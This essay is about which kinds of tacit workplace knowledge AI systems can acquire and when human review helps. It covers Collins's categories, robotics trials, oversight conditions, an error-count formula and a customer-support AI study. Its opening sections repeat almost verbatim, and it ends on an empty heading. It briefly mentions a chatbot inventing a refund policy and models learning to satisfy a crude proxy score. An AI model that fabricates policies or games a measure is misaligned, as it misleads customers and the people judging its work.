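# Which kinds of tacit organizational knowledge AI systems can acquire, and which need human oversight

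## Kinds of tacit knowledge, how models learn, and what a human check can add

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people haven't put into words, or can't. Examples are a nurse's sense that a patient is about to get worse and an accounts clerk's knowledge of which supplier always gets the tax code wrong. Explicit knowledge is what people have set down in words, numbers, diagrams or code that others can use. Organizations need both. A manual rarely covers a whole job, so new staff learn a good part of it by working next to someone who can already do it.

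Organizations are giving a growing share of their work to AI systems, especially language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. These systems learn from records, so it is unclear how much unrecorded know-how they acquire. When people doubt that a system has enough of it, they often have a person check its output. That person sometimes catches mistakes, but sometimes approves whatever the system produces or changes correct answers.

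Most writing on tacit knowledge goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, and his remark that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes his example from *The Tacit Dimension*: we can pick out a face we know among a million others, but usually cannot say how. Polanyi thought that such know-how passes from master to apprentice by imitation, and that the apprentice picks up rules without noticing. *A Toolkit for Travelling Facts* objects that someone could surely describe a craftsman's gestures or draw them. Polanyi's face example has become awkward too, because software now learns to recognize faces from labelled photographs without anyone writing down how it is done.

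In a 2014 paper, the economist David Autor used Polanyi's remark to explain which jobs resisted computers, and called the problem Polanyi's paradox. A conventional program can only do a task whose steps a programmer can spell out, so computers first took over work such as bookkeeping and repetitive assembly. Humans kept the work that needed judgement, common sense or a feel for people and places, which protected both well-paid managers and badly paid cleaners. Autor saw two ways round the obstacle. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until a rigid machine can cope with them, as warehouse operators do when they lay out a floor for robots, or they can use machine learning to infer the unstated rules from examples. The results of machine learning were patchy in 2014 but have improved greatly since. Machines can plainly learn some of what people leave unsaid, so asking only whether they can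 learn what people cannot say is too coarse, and one also needs to know why each thing went unsaid.

### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

Harry Collins, a sociologist whose first paper described how physicists learned to build a new laser, thinks that people leave know-how unsaid for three different reasons. They rarely notice the difference because, in every case, a newcomer has to learn the know-how by spending time with somebody who has it. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of his 2010 book on the subject, he admits that his earlier writings mixed the three together.

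Relational tacit knowledge is know-how that someone could write down but nobody has. Collins says it is tacit "for no deep reason". Sometimes people keep it secret, and sometimes an expert doesn't mention it because they don't realize the newcomer lacks it. Commoncog's *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge*, a practitioner's summary of the book, adds that explaining may take too much time, or that the only people who know may be bad teachers. The accounts clerk's supplier with the wrong tax code is one example. Another comes from a study Collins published in 2001. Only one group in the world, a Russian one, could measure the quality factor of small sapphire crystals. After a member of that group worked with physicists in a Glasgow laboratory for about a week, the Glasgow physicists could do it too.

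Somatic tacit knowledge depends on what a body and brain can do. A skilled typist who starts to think about the position of the keys slows down, and a baker can tell a newcomer how to knead without the newcomer's hands being any the wiser. The reason for the silence lies in human limits. Polanyi himself gave a formula for staying upright on a bicycle: a rider who tips by an angle α at speed v should steer into a curve whose radius r follows

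r ∝ v²/α

No human rides a bicycle by working out how to balance, but a robot with fast enough reactions might. Collins takes this possibility to show that there is nothing deeply mysterious about the task of cycling. People have to learn it by trying and falling off because of how they are built.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group and changes with it. Balancing a bicycle is somatic, but riding one through traffic also requires knowing how drivers and cyclists deal with each other, including how to catch a driver's eye at a junction, and this differs between Amsterdam, Delhi and Beijing. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, explains that Collins places such know-how in society rather than in the individual because he likens the connections between people's brains to those between the neurons of a single brain. An individual can draw on it only through social embedding,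 which means taking part in the group's life over time and letting its members correct his or her judgement.

Commoncog's workplace example is Toyota. Taiichi Ohno long resisted writing down the company's production system but eventually published a book about it. Competitors read the book, and some hired Toyota's experts, but they still could not reproduce the system, while a new recruit at Toyota soon picked up what was needed. I would not put too much weight on this story, since a rival might fail for more ordinary reasons, such as managers who did not want to change or suppliers who could not deliver on time. It does show that a good description and a few experts may not be enough to reproduce such a system.

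## Kinds of tacit knowledge, how models learn, and what a human check can add

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people haven't put into words, or can't. A nurse who senses that a patient is about to get worse has it, as does an accounts clerk who knows which supplier always gets the tax code wrong. Explicit knowledge is what people have set down in words, numbers, diagrams or code that others can use. Organizations need both. A manual rarely covers a whole job, so new staff learn a good part of it by working next to someone who can already do it.

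Organizations are giving a growing share of their work to AI systems, especially language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. These systems learn from records, so it is unclear whether they acquire know-how that nobody recorded. When people doubt that a system has enough of this know-how, they often assign someone to check its output. That person sometimes catches mistakes, but sometimes approves whatever the system produces or changes answers that were right.

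Most writing on the subject goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who remarked that "we can know more than we can tell". His example, quoted in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* from his book *The Tacit Dimension*, is that we can pick out a familiar face among a million others but usually cannot say how. Polanyi thought that such know-how passes from master to apprentice by imitation, and that the apprentice picks up rules without noticing. *A Toolkit for Travelling Facts* objects that someone could presumably describe or draw a craftsman's gestures. The face example has also become awkward, because software now learns to recognize faces from labelled photographs without anyone having to write down how to do it.

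In a 2014 paper, the economist David Autor used Polanyi's remark to explain which jobs resisted computers, and called the problem Polanyi's paradox. A conventional program can do a task only if a programmer spells out the steps, so computers first took over work whose steps people could state, such as bookkeeping and repetitive assembly. Work that needed judgement, common sense or a feel for people and places stayed with humans, which protected both well-paid managers and badly paid cleaners. Autor saw two ways round the obstacle. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until a rigid machine can cope with them, as warehouse operators do when they lay out a floor for robots, or they can use machine learning to infer the unstated rules from examples. The results of machine learning were patchy in 2014 but have improved so much that it is now too coarse to ask whether a machine can learn what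 people cannot say. Machines can clearly learn some of what people leave unsaid, and knowing why it went unsaid helps to show which kinds they can learn.

### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins thinks that know-how stays unsaid for three different reasons. People rarely notice the difference because, in every case, a newcomer has to get the know-how by spending time with somebody who has it. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of his 2010 book, Collins admits that his earlier writings had mixed the three reasons together.

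Relational tacit knowledge is know-how that someone could write down but nobody has. Collins says it is tacit "for no deep reason". People keep it secret, or an expert does not realize that a newcomer lacks it and so never mentions it. Commoncog's *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge*, a practitioner's summary of the book, adds that explaining may take too much time, or that the only people who know may be bad teachers. The clerk's knowledge of the supplier with the wrong tax code is one example. Another comes from a study that Collins published in 2001. At first, only one group in the world, a Russian one, could measure the quality factor of small sapphire crystals. Physicists in Glasgow learned to do it after about a week of working with a member of that group in their laboratory.

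Somatic tacit knowledge depends on what a body and brain can do. A baker can explain kneading for an hour and the apprentice will still have to learn it by hand. A skilled typist who starts to think about the position of the keys slows down. The obstacle lies in human limits. Polanyi himself gave a formula for staying upright on a bicycle: a rider who tips by an angle α at speed v should steer into a curve whose radius r follows

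r ∝ v²/α

People don't ride a bicycle by working this out. A robot with fast enough reactions might, and Collins takes that possibility to mean that this part of cycling is less tacit than it seemed. People have to learn it by trying and falling off because of how they are built.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group and changes with it. Balancing a bicycle is somatic knowledge, but riding one through traffic also takes a sense of how drivers and cyclists deal with each other, including how to catch a driver's eye at a junction. These conventions differ between Amsterdam, Delhi and Beijing. Collins places such know-how in society rather than in the individual. *Personal or Collective Knowledge* (Taber, 2013) explains that Collins likens the connections between people's brains to those between the neurons of a single brain. An individual can draw on this knowledge only through social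 embedding, which means taking part in the group's life over time so that its members form and correct the individual's judgement.

Commoncog uses Toyota as its workplace example. Taiichi Ohno long resisted writing down the company's production system but eventually published a book about it. Most competitors could not adopt the system from the book, and those who hired Toyota's experts could not reproduce it either, while a new recruit inside Toyota soon picked up what the system needed. The example is limited evidence about tacit knowledge, because competitors can also fail for other reasons, such as managers who do not want to change. Still, a good description and a few experts were evidently not enough to reproduce the system.

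Collins grades the three kinds of tacit knowledge by how strongly they resist being made explicit: relational is weak, somatic medium, and collective strong. He holds that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but not collective knowledge, "as far as we can foresee". He writes that some genius might explain the social tomorrow, but that nobody will get there in small steps from what we know now. Commoncog's author approves of this account but disagrees that making collective knowledge explicit is impossible. Collins has since extended the argument to language models.

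Collins's scheme can classify the parts of a job, but hardly ever a whole job. When a reviewer offered the master craftsman's skill as an example of relational tacit knowledge, Collins objected that a craftsman's work nearly always contains all three kinds. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that, on Collins's account, a typist's skill becomes less tacit once somebody elsewhere builds a machine that types, although nothing about the typist has changed. The article concludes that Collins is classifying tasks, not knowledge. That may well be a philosophical fault, but it is almost an advantage for an organization deciding what to hand to a machine, because the organization also wants to know about the task.

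### Copying a movement and fitting an occasion

In their earlier book *The Shape of Actions*, Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch distinguished two kinds of action. Mimeomorphic actions are those people want to do the same way every time. The book's example, cited by the software-testing site DevelopSense, is a golf swing, in which the player tries to get rid of all variation. Polimorphic actions are those whose right form depends on the social setting.

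Greeting visitors is polimorphic, meaning that doing it properly requires different behavior in different situations. A receptionist who met every visitor with the same words and the same smile would soon offend someone, such as a courier in a hurry, a client whose husband died last week, or a colleague she greeted ten minutes ago. A machine that replayed a perfect recording of her best greeting would reproduce her movements but fail to greet people properly, because it would not adapt to the visitor or the situation.

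That argument works well against machines that replay the same behavior, but a language model will greet the courier and the widow differently if its input indicates which is which. The distinction alone therefore cannot settle what a model can learn, but it does show the need to check whether the model ever receives information about the features of the setting that make a response right.

### The bread-making machine

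The best-known test of these ideas took place at the Japanese company Matsushita, where engineers in the 1980s could not get a home bread-making machine to knead properly. One of the developers, Ikuko Tanaka, trained with the head baker of an Osaka hotel and noticed that he stretched the dough in a particular way as he kneaded. The team then added ribs inside the machine to produce a similar stretch, and the bread improved. Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi, two management scholars, presented this as a case of a company making a baker's tacit knowledge explicit and building it into a product and its manual. The story became a standard illustration in their field, and Gourlay, in a critique of the evidence for their theory, notes that Nonaka used it to show how practical know-how passes between people.

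For *The bread-making machine* (2007), Rodrigo Ribeiro and Harry Collins made bread by hand and with a breadmaker, then compared the actions involved before and after mechanization. The machine mimicked the mechanical side of only a few of the baker's actions and replaced some others with something different. The rest of its success depended on people whom a master baker does not need. A breadmaker's owner has to buy suitable flour, measure it, choose a programme, and decide whether the loaf is good enough to serve. Ribeiro and Collins call the machine a social prosthesis, fitted into a world that people have rearranged around it.

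Collins returns to the baker in his reply to the reviewers. He says that much of the work can be mechanized, but the judgment of how far a loaf can fall short and still be acceptable cannot, because the standard is collective.

Nonaka and Takeuchi were partly right, since Tanaka did learn something from the baker that the engineers lacked, and the machine did improve. Their mistake was to assume that the machine had all of the baker's skill. It is easy to make the same mistake with an AI system. If output stays good after a system takes over, the system may have acquired the know-how, or the staff around it may be supplying what it lacks unnoticed, and the output will look the same either way until those staff leave.

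### Robots on the production line

The bread machine needed a specially shaped drum for one movement, but robots now learn many movements from data. Google DeepMind released a new model for controlling robots in November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model, a type of model that takes in images and instructions and outputs movements.

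Its most practical trial took place on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), describes how Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 robots picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and placed them in sequenced containers. One model kept track of the workflow while another moved the arms and hands. The robots succeeded 96% of the time. This was a proof of concept, and the company did not disclose how many attempts there were or how long they took.

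Other tasks went less smoothly. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) compares success rates on individual tasks with those of an earlier model. The rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing the lid of a toolbox, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging mug and setting it on a table, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush.

A robot that fails at the dustpan task half the time cannot compete with a human cleaner. But progress has been strikingly fast, and it fits Collins's claim that nothing in principle prevents machines from acquiring somatic know-how. Once one robot has a bodily skill, its owner can also copy it as a file to another robot of the same design, which was never possible with people.

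The Mercedes task also succeeds partly because of its setting, as Autor and the bread-machine study would suggest, because the parts are in known bins and the containers have a fixed order. A 96% success rate means one failure in every 25 attempts, and on a car line somebody has to notice it.

### Two rival accounts of tacitness

Some economists think Collins overstates the importance of tacit knowledge. Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray argued in 2000 that much of what scholars call tacit is know-how that nobody has thought worth paying to write down. On this view, nearly all tacit knowledge is relational, and how much of it there is depends on the cost of writing it down. Commoncog gives this view some support. It notes that researchers who specialize in drawing out experts' know-how often need weeks or months, and that some know-how will stay unwritten simply because writing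 it down is too much trouble.

If the economists are right, AI should quickly shrink the stock of tacit knowledge, since a model that transcribes meetings and summarizes old correspondence makes it very easy to write things down. The Toyota story is evidence against their view, because somebody did the work of writing a book and it still did not pass on the know-how.

The philosopher Martin Davies approached the matter from a different side. In 1990 he asked what it would take for a network to have tacit knowledge of a rule, meaning more than behaviour that happens to fit the rule and less than a rule stored in readable form. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains his three conditions with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist sights with "Paris" or "Berlin":

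- Semantic description: the inputs and outputs must stand for something. Sentences about the Eiffel Tower do.
- Causal systematicity: a single mechanism inside the network must handle all the sentences about the Eiffel Tower. A network that had memorized each sentence separately would fail here, even if all its answers were right.
- Syntactic structure: those sentences must share some property inside the network that sets the common mechanism going.

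Davies himself thought that neural networks fail the condition of syntactic structure. The word "coffee" produces slightly different patterns of activity in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the patterns share no property that could cause further processing. Budding replies that the patterns don't need to be identical. Language models place words of similar meaning close together in a mathematical space, and that closeness can play the same causal role.

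Budding's evidence comes from experiments by Meng and colleagues, who found where a model stored a fact and changed it. After they edited the Eiffel Tower's location to Berlin, the model's description of the walk there included passing the Brandenburg Gate. Editing one memorized sentence would not have changed related answers in this way. Budding calls the evidence preliminary, and it concerns plain facts about cities, which are quite different from knowing how to handle an angry customer.

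Davies and Collins can both be right, because they use the word "knowledge" for different things. Collins would not call anything in a machine knowledge, because machines do not share our social life. Davies asks only how a system's internal workings produce its behaviour. His test is useful in practice whichever definition we accept, because a system with one mechanism for a whole class of cases has a chance of handling a new case of that class, while a system that stored the old cases one by one does not.

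### Four ways a model takes in know-how

A model can learn only from the information it receives. Traces are the records that skilled work leaves behind, such as chats, code changes, recordings or decisions. The four usual ways of giving a model know-how need different traces.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model gets a stretch of text and predicts the next word. A training program compares the prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make that word a little more likely. It repeats this an enormous number of times. People wrote the text for their own purposes, and the model picks up much that none of them set out to explain, such as grammar or the tone of a polite refusal. The model also acquires some collective know-how this way, but only from groups that write a great deal and only as it stood when they wrote,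 so it doesn't learn the customs of a particular purchasing department.

To reach those, a firm can train the model further on its own records. The procedure is much the same but uses far less text. The firm needs records that link each situation to what a skilled worker did about it, and preferably to how things turned out. Unless the records indicate the quality of the work, the model learns everyone's habits, including the bad ones. It may also learn the wrong thing from good records. Budding retells the case of an image model that seemed to recognize horses very well, until researchers found that it was responding to a watermark on all the horse pictures. Office records can also lead a model to the wrong pattern. If an experienced claims handler always calls the customer before deciding and nobody logs the calls, the model sees only the claim and the decision and has to find some other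 pattern to connect them.

Documents supplied at the time of use don't change the model's weights. The user or a search program gives the model the relevant handbook pages along with the question. Somebody must already have written those pages, kept them current, and filed them where a search will find them, so this method supplies only explicit knowledge. But when a rule changes, the firm can edit the page and the model's answers can change the same day, whereas training leaves last year's customs in the weights.

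The remaining method is reinforcement learning, or trial and error against a score. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. This needs no record of skilled work, so it can produce know-how that no person had, but it does need a score that somebody trusts. For software, a test that the program either passes or fails is enough. No such test exists for "an appropriate letter to a bereaved client", so the firm must ask people who know what is appropriate in that setting to rate the attempts. If the firm instead uses a simpler measure, such as the length of the letter or the absence of complaints, the model will learn to satisfy that measure.

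Models can learn relational knowledge in any of these ways once some trace of it exists, and bodily knowledge through recordings and practice. Collective knowledge is harder to learn because the group keeps changing its mind after the records end.

### Where the human stands, and whether it matters

Organizations usually try to fill such gaps with a person. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define human oversight as supervision of a system by at least one person, who typically has authority to influence its operation or effects. That person can stand in several places. A human in the loop must act before each decision of the system takes effect, like a doctor who has to sign every refusal. A human on the loop watches the system run and can step in, as a factory supervisor does with a hand near the stop button. A human over the loop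 decides where the organization may use the system at all, sets its limits, looks at results in bulk and can withdraw it. (The labels are not quite settled, and some writers say "over" where others say "on".)

Being in the loop leaves a human overseer little attention for each decision, although it seems to offer the most control. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked computer scientists and psychologists to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or just under 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They viewed other approaches more favorably, such as working out where the AI was weak and concentrating on borderline cases.

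The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organizations adopt many formal procedures because outsiders expect a proper organization to have them, which could explain why an organization would keep a check that does so little. Such a procedure brings legitimacy whether or not it helps the work, and the organization avoids looking closely because it might find that the procedure doesn't help. Meyer and Rowan called this ceremony. By extension, a ceremonial check is a human review that satisfies a rule or reassures outsiders but almost never changes an outcome for the better. This can happen even when the reviewer is conscientious and the manager who designed the review believes in it. The law may also require oversight, as European law and others now do for some uses of AI.

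Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions that distinguish effective oversight from ceremonial oversight. They consider reducing risk the main purpose of oversight.

The overseer needs causal power, the ability to affect the outcome. A stop button may be enough for a factory robot, while for a program that ranks university applicants, the right to disregard the ranking may be enough. The overseer lacks this power if the stop button doesn't work or the workplace routinely ignores objections.

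The overseer must also know enough about the system and the situation to recognize a risk and to know which action would reduce it. Sterz and colleagues add that this can include knowledge of norms and culture. The overseer may therefore need what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, which the system lacks and a newly hired agency reviewer may lack too.

Self-control means that the overseer can decide on an action and carry it through. Tiredness and boredom both undermine it. Watching a fleet of self-driving cars, for example, can be so uneventful that any normal person's mind wanders. Finally, fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the number of files closed has a reason to focus on closing files instead.

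Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, access to the facts and self-control are together enough to make someone morally responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports results consistent with this argument, from an experiment on how overseers saw their own role in a simulated drone crash. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less, and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash, than participants who had one.

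### Counting what a check removes

The conditions describe what a reviewer needs, but finding out whether the reviewer improves the results requires counting, and the count includes two opposite failures. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, lets errors through. Too little trust leads people to override good output, that is, to depart from what the system recommended. Sterz and colleagues report evidence of both.

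Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. Then, per decision,

errors removed = e·c − (1 − e)·f

Suppose a system with a 5% error rate makes 1,000 decisions, so 50 are wrong and 950 are right. The figures below are illustrative and don't come from any study.

| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Result |
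|---|---|---|---|
| c = 60%, f = 2% | 30 | 19 | 11 errors removed |
| c = 20%, f = 2% | 10 | 19 | 9 errors added |
| c = 2%, f = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 error removed |

The reviewer who corrects a fifth of the errors and rarely spoils a correct output still introduces more errors than they remove. The one who approves nearly everything does no harm, but corrects very few errors in 1,000 reviews. To break even, the share of errors a reviewer corrects (c) must be (1 − e)/e times the share of correct outputs they spoil (f), where e is the error rate. At an error rate of 5%, c must be 19 times f.

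This requirement gets harder to meet as the AI improves. If the system's error rate falls to 1%, 1,000 outputs contain 10 errors and 990 correct answers. The good reviewer from the top row corrects 6 of the errors but spoils about 20 of the correct answers. The check now adds about 14 errors, whereas before it removed 11, even though the reviewer is as skilled as before. This reviewer reduces the total number of errors only when the system's error rate is above about 3.2%.

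An organization can improve the net result by choosing which cases the reviewer sees. Sterz and colleagues describe a design in which the program offers a set of answers that very probably contains the right one. A single answer takes effect without review, but if the set holds several, a person chooses among them. This raised accuracy on certain tasks. The formula suggests one reason why sorting helps. Suppose the program flags 100 of the 1,000 cases as doubtful, and these include 30 of the 50 errors. The weak reviewer from the middle row added a net 9 errors when checking all 1,000 cases. Given only the 100 doubtful ones, the same reviewer corrects 6 errors and spoils one or two correct outputs, for a net reduction of 4 to 5 errors.

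Errors seldom do equal harm, though the comparison above treats them as if they did. In the middle row, the reviewer corrects 10 errors and creates 19, which is still worthwhile if each corrected error would have done more than about twice as much harm as each new one. A hospital might accept many needless second scans to avoid one missed tumour. But if the new errors are more harmful, as when a bank freezes honest customers' accounts to stop small frauds, even the reviewer in the top row could do more harm than good.

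## A customer-support assistant trained on good agents' chats

In late 2020, a large American software firm began giving its customer-support agents an AI assistant that had learned from the chats of their most successful colleagues. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 of the firm's agents and found that the assistant raised the number of issues an agent resolved per hour by 15% on average.

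The firm sells business software. These agents, most of them in the Philippines, answer technical questions from owners of small American businesses by chat. A session lasts about 40 minutes on average, most of it spent finding out what is wrong. The best agents ask more questions before they suggest anything, which takes longer at first but keeps them from solving the wrong problem. Newcomers had little chance to learn this. Their managers coached them once a week from a handful of chats, and often just told them to reduce their handling time.

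### How the assistant learned

The assistant's developer, a separate company, started from OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and trained it further on a large set of conversations between customers and agents. Labels on each conversation distinguished good examples from bad by recording outcomes, such as whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took. The developer also gave chats by top performers extra weight in training. A further round of training favoured replies that showed empathy or pointed to the right technical document, and discouraged unprofessional language.

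The assistant learned from top performers' chats, so nobody had to explain what those agents were doing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that much of this skill is hard to quantify, including knowing when to ask a clarifying question and how to calm an angry customer.

During a chat, the assistant showed the agent suggested replies and links to the firm's internal documentation. Only the agent saw these, and could send, edit or ignore each suggested reply. One simple phrase the model had learned to suggest, "Happy to help you get this fixed asap", tended to go with good outcomes. Where the developer had too little training data on a topic, the assistant offered nothing.

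### Measuring the effect

Managers chose which agents got the assistant, and those they chose were already resolving 2.0 issues an hour, against 1.7 for agents who never got it, so simply comparing the two groups would mislead. The staggered rollout allowed a fairer comparison. Each agent had to attend a three-hour online training session, only two people ran these sessions, and the budget limited the number of places. Managers also spread each team across different sessions to avoid disrupting service. The share of an average team with access rose from about 5% in October 2020 to 70% by January 2021. Colleagues in the same office could therefore start months apart, and those still waiting show roughly how the others would have done without the assistant.

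The researchers put this into an equation:

y_it = δ_t + α_i + β·AI_it + γ·X_it + ε_it

Here y is the number of issues that agent i resolved per hour in month t. The term δ captures anything that affected everybody that month, such as tax season. α is the agent's own usual level, X is time in the job, and ε is what remains unexplained. AI equals 1 once the agent has access to the assistant and 0 before, so β is the assistant's effect. The estimate of β was 0.30 extra issues an hour on a base of just under 2, which is the 15% increase.

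This method assumes that, without the assistant, early and late starters would have developed in the same way. If managers had given access first to agents who were about to improve anyway, the estimate would be too high. To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues replaced each agent's start date with the date the first person on that agent's team got access, and the gain rose to 0.55. A small randomized pilot from August 2020, with about 50 agents, gave similar results. It is weaker evidence than a randomized trial usually provides, because they had no data on the control group and had to compare the pilot agents with all other agents without access.

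The 2023 working paper has slightly different figures. It covers 5,179 agents and reports an average gain of 14%, with a gain of 34% for novices and less skilled agents, compared with 30% in the later version. It also makes a stronger claim about the cause, arguing that these systems work by capturing and spreading the behaviour of the most productive agents, while the later version says only that they may be able to do so.

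### Who gained

The assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 36% among the least skilled fifth of agents but made no significant difference among the most skilled fifth. Agents in their first month gained 0.7 issues an hour, while those with more than a year's experience gained nothing. New agents who had the assistant from the start were resolving 2.5 issues an hour after two months, a level that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach.

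The best agents solved a slightly smaller share of problems, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. This could be a statistical illusion, since people selected for an excellent few months often do less well in the next few. The researchers checked for this effect and found no strong sign of it, but they tested issues per hour, not the two quality measures. The decline is more credible because quality also fell slightly among the longest-serving agents, who were grouped by time in the job rather than by performance.

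The gain also depended on how common the problem was. Payroll and account access made up half of all chats, and agents finished these about 10% faster with the assistant. The largest reduction in chat time was 14%, on moderately rare topics, compared with 11% for the rarest tenth of chats. Even a novice can reset a password unaided, and the model had few examples of very rare problems to learn from. The firm's agents had together seen moderately rare problems often enough to train a model, but any one agent had seldom met them.

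### Did know-how pass to the agents?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that it did. The first comes from the agents' language. The researchers converted the text of the chats into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, then measured how similar different agents' texts were on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The similarity between high-skilled and low-skilled agents stayed at about 0.55 without the assistant and rose to 0.61 with it. This increase is larger than it looks, because a skilled agent's own chats from before and after the assistant arrived scored only 0.67. The less skilled agents changed their language more than the top performers did, so most of the convergence came from less skilled agents writing more like skilled ones.

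The paper calls this analysis "only suggestive", because the text of a chat also depends on what the customer asks, and a change in the mix of topics could make agents sound more alike. Agents also sent some of the model's suggestions word for word, which would have made their chats more alike even if the agents had learned nothing.

Software failures helped with this second problem. The assistant occasionally stopped working for a few minutes or hours (once, in September 2020, because an engineer's test crashed it), and agents had to work without it. They still finished chats 15% to 25% faster than before they first got access. The improvement was small in outages one month after an agent got access and larger after three months, which is consistent with gradual learning. Agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start stayed faster during outages, while those who had mostly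 ignored them showed no improvement.

This is the study's best evidence that know-how moved from some people to others through a model. But outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy, and the chats during them may have differed from the usual ones. The study also had no hourly data on whether problems got solved, so it is unclear whether these faster chats were as good. The agents who followed the advice chose to do so and may have been quicker learners anyway.

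### Why support chats suit a model

Most of what the agents learned was probably relational, in Collins's terms. A good agent could have told a new one to ask more questions at the start, but rarely had the chance. Some of what they learned was collective. Filipino agents often wished customers a "blessed day", which is correct English but uncommon in the United States. With the assistant, agents wrote more like native speakers of American English, especially agents in the Philippines. Americans write enough for a model to learn such customs, and an agent in Manila can then use them without having lived in the United States.

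Few jobs leave records so well suited to training a model. The customer and agent communicate only through chat, so the training data contained nearly everything either knew about the other. The firm also recorded how each chat ended. Cases recurred, with 16 topics covering more than 90% of chats, and the product was fairly stable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that where products change quickly, a model trained on old chats might promote outdated practices.

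### What the agent still did

No suggestion reached a customer until a human agent sent it. On average, agents followed only 38% of the suggestions, and they wrote their own replies when the assistant offered none. The study had no group of customers whom the model answered alone, so we cannot tell from it how many bad suggestions the agents stopped. Agents who followed more of the suggestions gained more, about 25% in the most compliant fifth against 10% in the least compliant, so rejecting suggestions was not in itself a sign of good judgement.

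The small fall in quality among the best agents complicates this. For a novice, the model's suggestion is often better than what she would have written. An expert sees a blend of her own habits and other people's, which may be a little worse than her own reply but quicker to send. Novices should therefore usually defer to such a system, and experts should do so much less. But highly skilled agents increased their use of the suggestions as fast as everyone else. A firm could respond by showing its best agents suggestions only when they ask for them.

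The company keeps training the model on its best agents' chats, which gives it another reason to encourage those agents to write their own replies. If they send the model's replies instead, later versions have less new skill to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no decline, but their study covered a short period.

Pay makes the problem worse because employers generally don't pay top workers for what they contribute to training data, according to the 2023 paper. Managers at this firm estimated that bonuses tied to targets such as chats per hour made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay. An agent who spent an extra half hour working out a new solution could lose money, even if the model later used that solution to help thousands of customers. Firms also commonly raise their targets when too many agents meet them, so spreading the best agents' know-how through the model might make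 those agents' own bonuses harder to earn.

### When firms let the AI answer alone

The model behind this assistant dates from 2020, so the 15% figure is a poor guide to what current systems can do. Many firms now let AI talk to customers directly, which removes the person who could discard a bad reply. Air Canada's chatbot, for instance, made up a refund policy, and the airline had to refund a customer $880 (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*).

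Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that a chatbot was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents (Fortune, 2024). The technology writer Gergely Orosz tried the bot and found that it recited the documentation accurately, then quickly passed him to a human. In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had focused too much on cost and ended up with "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person.

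This retreat was smaller than headlines suggested. According to Ivanova, Klarna had taken on two freelance agents in a pilot scheme and still did not replace employees who left. Later that year, Siemiatkowski said the AI was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, Customer Experience Dive reported. Those are the company's own figures for volume and cost, and they don't show whether quality recovered.

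Other firms have mostly been more cautious, though Salesforce cut its support staff from about 9,000 to about 5,000. In November, *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reported the results of a survey of 275 heads of customer service by the research firm Gartner. Only 21% had cut agents because of AI, almost the same share as Gartner (2025) had found a year earlier, and the average cut was 16.7% of the workforce. Another 11% planned to rehire people after earlier cuts, and 7% had already done so. Gartner's analysts blame firms for cutting staff based on what they expected from AI, before it had delivered. Rehiring is expensive partly because departing staff take their experience with them, and new recruits have to build it up again.

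Customers want to be able to reach a person even when the AI helps them. *If GenAI provides support, customers want access to a human* (Davison, 2026) describes another Gartner survey, in which half of respondents said that generative AI made dealing with companies easier and 87% called the option of a human agent essential.

A field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba gives a better idea of what human workers add. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), an AI agent answered customers and human workers could take over. When the AI handled a whole chat, customers were no more likely to try again than when a human did, but they gave lower ratings, which the study attributes to the AI's communication style. When a question went beyond the AI's abilities and a human took over, the service was as good as in chats that humans had handled throughout.

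Handovers worked badly when they came only after an algorithm had detected that the customer was frustrated or sceptical. Repeat attempts rose by 6 percentage points and ratings fell sharply, though some of these customers might have been hard to please whoever answered. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative, before the algorithm flagged the chat, did better and could resolve the problem and partly restore the customer's mood. Presumably they had noticed that the chat was going wrong before the algorithm did, and a firm that brings in a person only after the algorithm flags a chat would lose these earlier interventions.

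## Maths tutors whose method a model put into words

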